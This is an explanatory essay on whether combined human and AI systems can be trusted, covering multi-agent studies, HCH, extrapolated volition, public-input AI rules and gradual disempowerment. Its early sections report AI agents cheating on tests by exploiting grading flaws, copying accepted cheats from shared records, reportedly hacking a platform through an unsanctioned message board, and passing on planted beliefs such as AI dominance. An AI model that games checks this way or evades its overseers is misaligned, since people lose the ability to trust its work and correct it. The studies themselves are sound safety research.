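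Much of the cheating came from telling agents that their code would be accepted. When agents were told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated before they had seen another agent do it, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record and still showed other agents a method, and 34% of the agents that saw them there cheated.

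Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network included one agent that always cheated, and every agent could see the work of six neighbours, without any labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheating agent doesn't always lead others in its network to cheat.

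Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest teammate warned them, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether another teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat. Similarly, in the dice experiments described earlier, people were more likely to lie after seeing a partner lie.

Vaid had to supply the first cheat in most of the experiments, and agents could not pass any of the problems honestly. The results show how easily cheating can spread in these conditions, but not how common it is in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

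Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to cheat and showed their work to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The two studies used different tasks and model versions, and each found large differences between versions from the same company, so it would be premature to conclude that models from one company are honest and those from another aren't.

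### Agents that report cheats

In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described a group of agents in which some cheated and others tried to stop them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reports that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked together on 71 unsolved mathematical problems. They could message one another, post on a public board and study accepted proofs in a shared library. In the first hour they honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading and its false proofs entered the library. Within half an hour, the group had false proofs accepted for the other 34 problems.

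| What the agents did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected or reported the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 objected, though nobody had asked them to look for it. They checked the library, warned others, organised a boycott and asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters. But their complaints went to an inbox that nobody read until the experiment was over. Only the first agent to submit a proof could get credit for a problem, so every false proof took away an honest agent's chance to get credit for that problem. Some agents that changed sides had seen others cheat without consequences and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff.

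The researchers compared the library to the shared fisheries and irrigation systems that Ostrom studied. Like her successful groups, the agents could all see what the others were doing. But they lacked penalties, a way to settle disputes and any power to change the rules. Cutting off communication would have slowed the spread of the cheat, but it would also have kept honest agents from discovering and exposing it.

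The problem has also appeared outside deliberate studies of teamwork. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, during an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how much the agents corrupted one another, because they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

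### What limits the spread

Some ideas spread much less easily than cheating. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed messages to make agents adopt a belief and pass it on. They put one agent with such a message into a team of six working on a coding project. Some beliefs were harmless, such as devotion to whales, and others were dangerous, such as the view that AI should dominate people.

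The harmful beliefs spread less well than the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all resisted the message about AI dominance, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible. Messages also rarely spread far when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, though larger networks of agents would give such messages more chances to evolve.

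Cheating may spread more easily than a planted belief about whales because it helps agents finish their task, while the belief distracts them from it. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible to the planted beliefs, which fits this explanation.

Review can also work when the fault is visible in the work itself. Hu and colleagues found that fewer cheats got through when coding agents checked their own work or a separate agent did, although the separate checkers also rejected some honest solutions. A reviewer can recognise a cheat by reading one program, whereas the danger in the sepsis system often appeared only when someone ran the whole system. Agents can learn from cheats that a reviewer has rejected, so it may be safer to keep rejected work out of the shared record, but Vaid leaves that to future experiments.

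## Whether combined human and AI systems can be trusted with large decisions

Whether people can trust a combined system of humans and AI with a large public decision depends on which part of the decision they hand over, because such decisions often have no correct answer to check the result against. By contrast, anyone who knows what correct code should do can catch an agent that cheats on a programming test.

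### Facts, means and ends

Suppose the ten farmers consult a system that combines their judgments with those of several AI models. They could ask whether the dam would hold in a flood, which is a question of fact, or for the cheapest way to bring water to nine farms, which is a question about means. They could also ask whether the nine farms' gain justifies flooding the tenth, which is a question about ends, meaning what the group should try to achieve and for whom.

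Factual answers build up a track record, because people eventually find out whether dams hold. If a system has answered 1,000 such questions without a mistake, its error rate on similar questions is very probably below 0.3%. (After n trials with no failures, statisticians put the upper limit at about 3/n, with 95% confidence.)

People can only partly check advice about how to reach a goal, because choosing a method often involves choosing other goals that nobody wrote down. The farmers can see whether the water arrived and what it cost. But the cheapest canal might run through a neighbour's orchard, and a system told only to keep costs down would have no reason to avoid it.

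No later event shows whether flooding the tenth farm was justified. The farmers could ask themselves after ten years whether they are glad they did it, but by then nine of them will be used to the income and the tenth may have moved away. The system may also have changed their minds. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this performative target shift: an AI system's actions alter the values by which people later judge it. If years of using AI make people more willing to let it decide, surveys will show growing approval, even if the same people would once have objected. Großmann also distinguishes deciding what an AI system should aim at from finding out what people want. More data helps mainly with the second.

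Easy cases provide some evidence about whether a system's goals are good. If a system recommends flooding one of ten farms so that the owners of the other nine can gain a dollar each, people can reject it. But such tests cover only questions on which people already agree, and a group most needs help with questions on which its members don't agree.

The success of human swarms and mixed groups on tasks with right answers is weak evidence about whether they would choose good goals, which limits Rosenberg's case for collective superintelligence.

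### What humanity would want if it knew more

One response is to take the ends from people but correct for their mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows that it is in box B will please Fred more by giving him that one. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI do something similar for all of humanity:

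1. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.
2. It estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and whether the person's wishes would still contradict each other.
3. It looks for wishes that most of these better-informed people would strongly share and few would strongly oppose.
4. It acts on those wishes and leaves other matters alone.

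This differs from a majority vote. Ten fully informed farmers would probably still split nine to one over the dam, so the AI wouldn't build it on that basis. But it might find that all ten would accept a dam with fair compensation, even if nobody had thought of that yet.

The proposal has two attractions. It leaves room for moral progress, whereas an AI that had locked in what Europeans wanted in 1700 might have preserved the slave trade. It also gives rivals less reason to fight over who builds the AI, since its builders don't get to give it their own values.

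But nobody could tell whether the method had worked. If the AI announced that a wiser humanity would want to abandon its cities, people who objected might be making the kind of mistake the method should correct, or they might have noticed that the AI was broken. Yudkowsky considered letting someone inspect the predicted outcome and veto it, but this person would have today's ignorance and prejudices, which the method was supposed to remove.

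The predicted wishes may also depend on how the prediction is made. A person who learns about factory farming before economics may end up with different views from someone who learns about them in the opposite order, and knowing more doesn't determine which order is right. Someone also has to decide whose wishes count at the start, and whether to include those of children, future people and animals. If the AI finds little agreement among people's wishes, it will do very little, and somebody else will have to make the contested decisions.

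Nobody knows how to build such a system. Yudkowsky himself later described it as too complicated for a first attempt, and as a goal for when people can already control powerful AI well.

### A large reasoner made of small steps

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed keeping human judgment inside the reasoning process. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), he imagined a person called Hugh who answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to help him. The process is recursive, as is its name, HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH".

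To answer the question about the dam, Hugh might ask the machine about flood risk, farm incomes, the law, other water sources and what the tenth farmer would accept. Each answer comes from an imagined copy of Hugh, who can ask further questions. If Hugh and his copies each ask five questions, and this continues for six levels, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5⁶ = 19,531 Hughs. If each works for an hour, they do about ten years of full-time work in total, though each handles only a small piece.

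Developers could approximate this by training a model to imitate Hugh working with a few assistants. They would then use copies of that model as his new assistants, train another model to imitate the stronger combination, and repeat. Christiano hoped that each model would stay close to what a person would approve, because a person with good assistants would judge every round of training. He thought HCH was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

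Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then combined the summaries until one covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. Readers of the books gave 5% of the final summaries a score of six out of seven, about the average for summaries written by people. Many of the rest read like lists of events. Much stronger models now exist, but the method could still miss a theme that doesn't appear in any single passage.

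A moral problem can disappear in the same way, as it did for the AI teams that worked on sepsis. A harmful question can be split into 19,531 harmless ones.

Mistakes can also add up. If each Hugh answers 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the tree will contain about 195 mistakes. If seven people answer each question and the majority answer stands, the expected number of mistakes falls below 0.01, provided their mistakes are unrelated. But the tree contains copies of one man, so a prejudice or a persuasive bad argument that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest.

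In HCH (Humans Consulting HCH), a person called Hugh answers questions with help from simulated copies of himself, which can consult further copies in a branching tree. HCH seems better suited to establishing facts and working out how to reach goals than to choosing the goals. At best, it reveals what Hugh would decide after thinking for a very long time. Replacing Hugh with a committee brings back the problem of combining conflicting interests at every branch of the tree.

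### Writing AI rules from public input

AI companies have asked people what rules an AI system should follow. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, began working with OpenAI and Anthropic on what it called alignment assemblies. The project argued in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* that markets and regulators were too slow or too crude to direct AI towards the public good. The first pilot, with OpenAI, asked Americans which risks from AI worried them most (Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*).

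The project with Anthropic also trained a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

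Software then sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other:

| | Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing | Everyone agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 100% | 60% | 87% | 0.60 |
| Statement B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

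Statement A is slightly more popular overall, but B has the higher score because both groups like it. The researchers kept the statements scoring above about 0.72, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own rules. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on these rules and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

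About half the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped. The public's rules emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its rules.

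The scoring method gives a sizeable minority something close to a veto, but this wouldn't have helped the tenth farmer, because one person in ten is too few for the software to treat as a group. The method also favours statements on which people already agree. Nearly everyone wants an AI to be honest and respectful, but it is harder to decide what it should do when honesty hurts someone. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

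In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, a researcher and an automated system each drafted changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

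LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists some results of OpenAI's collective alignment work. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a general audience, whatever the topic. It rejected participants' wish for more political content tailored to particular people, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults. The rejection is easy to defend, because someone judging a single tailored message can't see how a million of them would affect an election. But it also shows that participants were only giving advice. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

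The 80% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, and OpenAI had already trained that model on human preference data.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used participants' own criteria for good answers, about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to include Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request, but they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

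Such disagreements persist in larger samples. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the answers they preferred. People who name the same value can also mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people who all value truthfulness disagree about how to establish the truth.

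### Who kept the final say

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits Anthropic staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models for contributions. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) points out that the document is 79 pages long but doesn't mention Anthropic's experiment with public input, and that it places Anthropic's instructions above those of customers and users. Abiri praises the company for explaining its reasoning but says that publishing a decision doesn't make it democratic.

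The public's rules would not necessarily have been better. A thousand people voting on one-line statements for a few minutes may overlook things that specialists would notice after months of work. But specialists mostly know about facts and how to reach goals, which gives them less claim to choose the goals for everyone else.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback methods, including collective alignment. But a June 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, concluded that AI companies had explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. The companies also began these projects after settling the largest question, which is whether anyone should build a given system at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes that the first decision open to the public.

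### When institutions stop needing people

Public input matters only as long as people can make institutions act on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this ability even if no AI system ever seized power. They think economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting, buying, striking and boycotting, and because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. That need forces institutions to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to help. This tendency to serve people out of need is called implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate it because no society has ever been without it.

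Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for work about 60%. Most people can spend because they earn. If AI does the work for less, wages shrink, and companies gain less by making what people want. This loss of implicit alignment also weakens people's deliberate influence over companies. Strikes lose force when software can replace the strikers, and boycotts lose force when consumers provide little of a company's revenue.

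A company that wanted to keep its staff could lose business to one that replaced them with AI. Copying a trained AI system takes only computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers must also follow wage, safety and tax rules for people that mostly don't apply to software. Once students and firms expect AI to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn or teach it, which makes AI replace people sooner.

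People might stay comfortable for a long time. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's share of spending falls from 70% to 14%. If prices stay the same, people can buy twice as much as before, but 86% of spending now serves other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If companies running AI systems then bid up the price of land and energy to four times its old level, people can afford only half as much of both as they could before the growth. The extreme case is absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

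States have also depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed governments to extend schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to shoot their neighbours. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would lose less if its citizens were sick, uneducated or angry. AI surveillance could help such a government stop protests before they grew, and with automated forces it wouldn't need to persuade soldiers to obey. Elections might continue, but voters would have trouble enforcing a result that the government disliked.

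Institutions may not be able to correct one another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their work. Companies that profit from replacing people could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI system do what its developers intend wouldn't be enough.

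### Does serving people depend on needing their work?

History suggests that an institution can need people's work without serving them. Slave owners needed their slaves' work more than most employers need any employee's. Work gives people power when they can refuse to do it, so implicit alignment depends heavily on legal rights and on having somewhere else to go.

People sometimes keep their influence after losing an economic role. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments are careful with their pensions because retirees vote. When electronic voting in effect gave poorly educated Brazilians the vote, states spent more on their health care, even though employers' need for their work hadn't grown. These examples suggest that voting gives people influence that doesn't depend on their economic role. But both come from societies that still needed most adults' work,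 so they don't show how long that influence would last if that need disappeared.

Oil states come closest to a test, since their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, some back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had taken most of the profits until the 1970s, and that once governments took control of their oil, it did hinder democracy.

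Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. So institutions that people built while they had power may survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegians, who do most of the country's work, pay a large share of its taxes and make up its army. AI could end all of these forms of dependence at once.

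Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would notice society sliding towards disaster, organise and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies. This differs from accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which each change strengthens the next and the slide meets no serious opposition. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI itself does. The future could then branch or reverse in ways that a smooth projection misses.

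There are signs of such opposition. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 63% of Americans favour pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow AI down. But Austin also describes officials and executives settling the rules in private meetings, with strong incentives to keep accelerating. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and expect it to get harder as AI improves, so the disagreement is largely about timing. Jedlička's objection is strong as long as a strike can stop an economy, and weaker after that. It also offers limited comfort, since severe social conflict could harm people too.

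No experiment can yet settle whether combined human and AI systems can be trusted with large decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for early signs, such as AI's share of GDP, measured separately from labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Conditions for trust

The farmers could make a reversible decision, such as letting a system run one canal gate for one season and taking back control if it did badly. If it made a mistake, they would lose part of a harvest. A company can likewise revise public rules for its AI, whereas an AI that remade the world according to humanity's predicted wishes might make changes that people could not reverse. But a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one if people lose the skills and staff they would need to take back control. Abiri describes an early example. The American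 government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude in early 2026, but the military went on using it in strikes on Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove.

**Outside audit.** In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, welcome this but doubt that it would reassure rivals, because the companies would choose the evaluators and define the acceptable risks. They compare the race to build AI to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare. If a hunter is 90% sure that each of nine others will stay, the chance that all nine stay is 39%. If the hunter is 99% sure of each, the chance rises to 91%, so checks that everyone trusts can make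 restraint worthwhile without a world government. Landemore and Tang propose that a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, provide these checks.

Austin has a similar objection to the testing body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. The companies modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but a government agency oversees the stockbrokers and none would oversee the AI companies. Governments may also have limited power over what the rules contain. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that free speech law is an obstacle to regulating the contents of an AI constitution in the United States. Auditors can check whether a system gets its facts right and follows its published rules, but they can't certify that the rules serve the right ends.

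**The right to contest or leave.** A right to object is only useful if someone has the power to respond, and the honest agents in Google DeepMind's experiment had no one like that to turn to. Leaving works for customers who can switch to another company, but less well for citizens, especially if every country they could move to runs on similar systems. None of the three proposals provides a way out by itself. For example, someone who rejects a prediction of what a wiser humanity would want still has to live in the world that results from it.

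**People whose consent still matters.** Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that rights are safest when violating them stops something from working. A country could therefore keep people in jobs where a refusal has consequences, such as judge, tax official and army officer, even after AI could do those jobs more cheaply. This would be slower and more expensive, and a country that did it alone might fall behind its rivals, so countries face the same problem as the stag hunters.

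AI systems might supply some of the missing refusals. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But as Abiri notes, Anthropic told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't necessarily use the same constitution to train models for the American military. A company can also retrain a model that refuses and update every copy at once, while an army of people is much harder to change.
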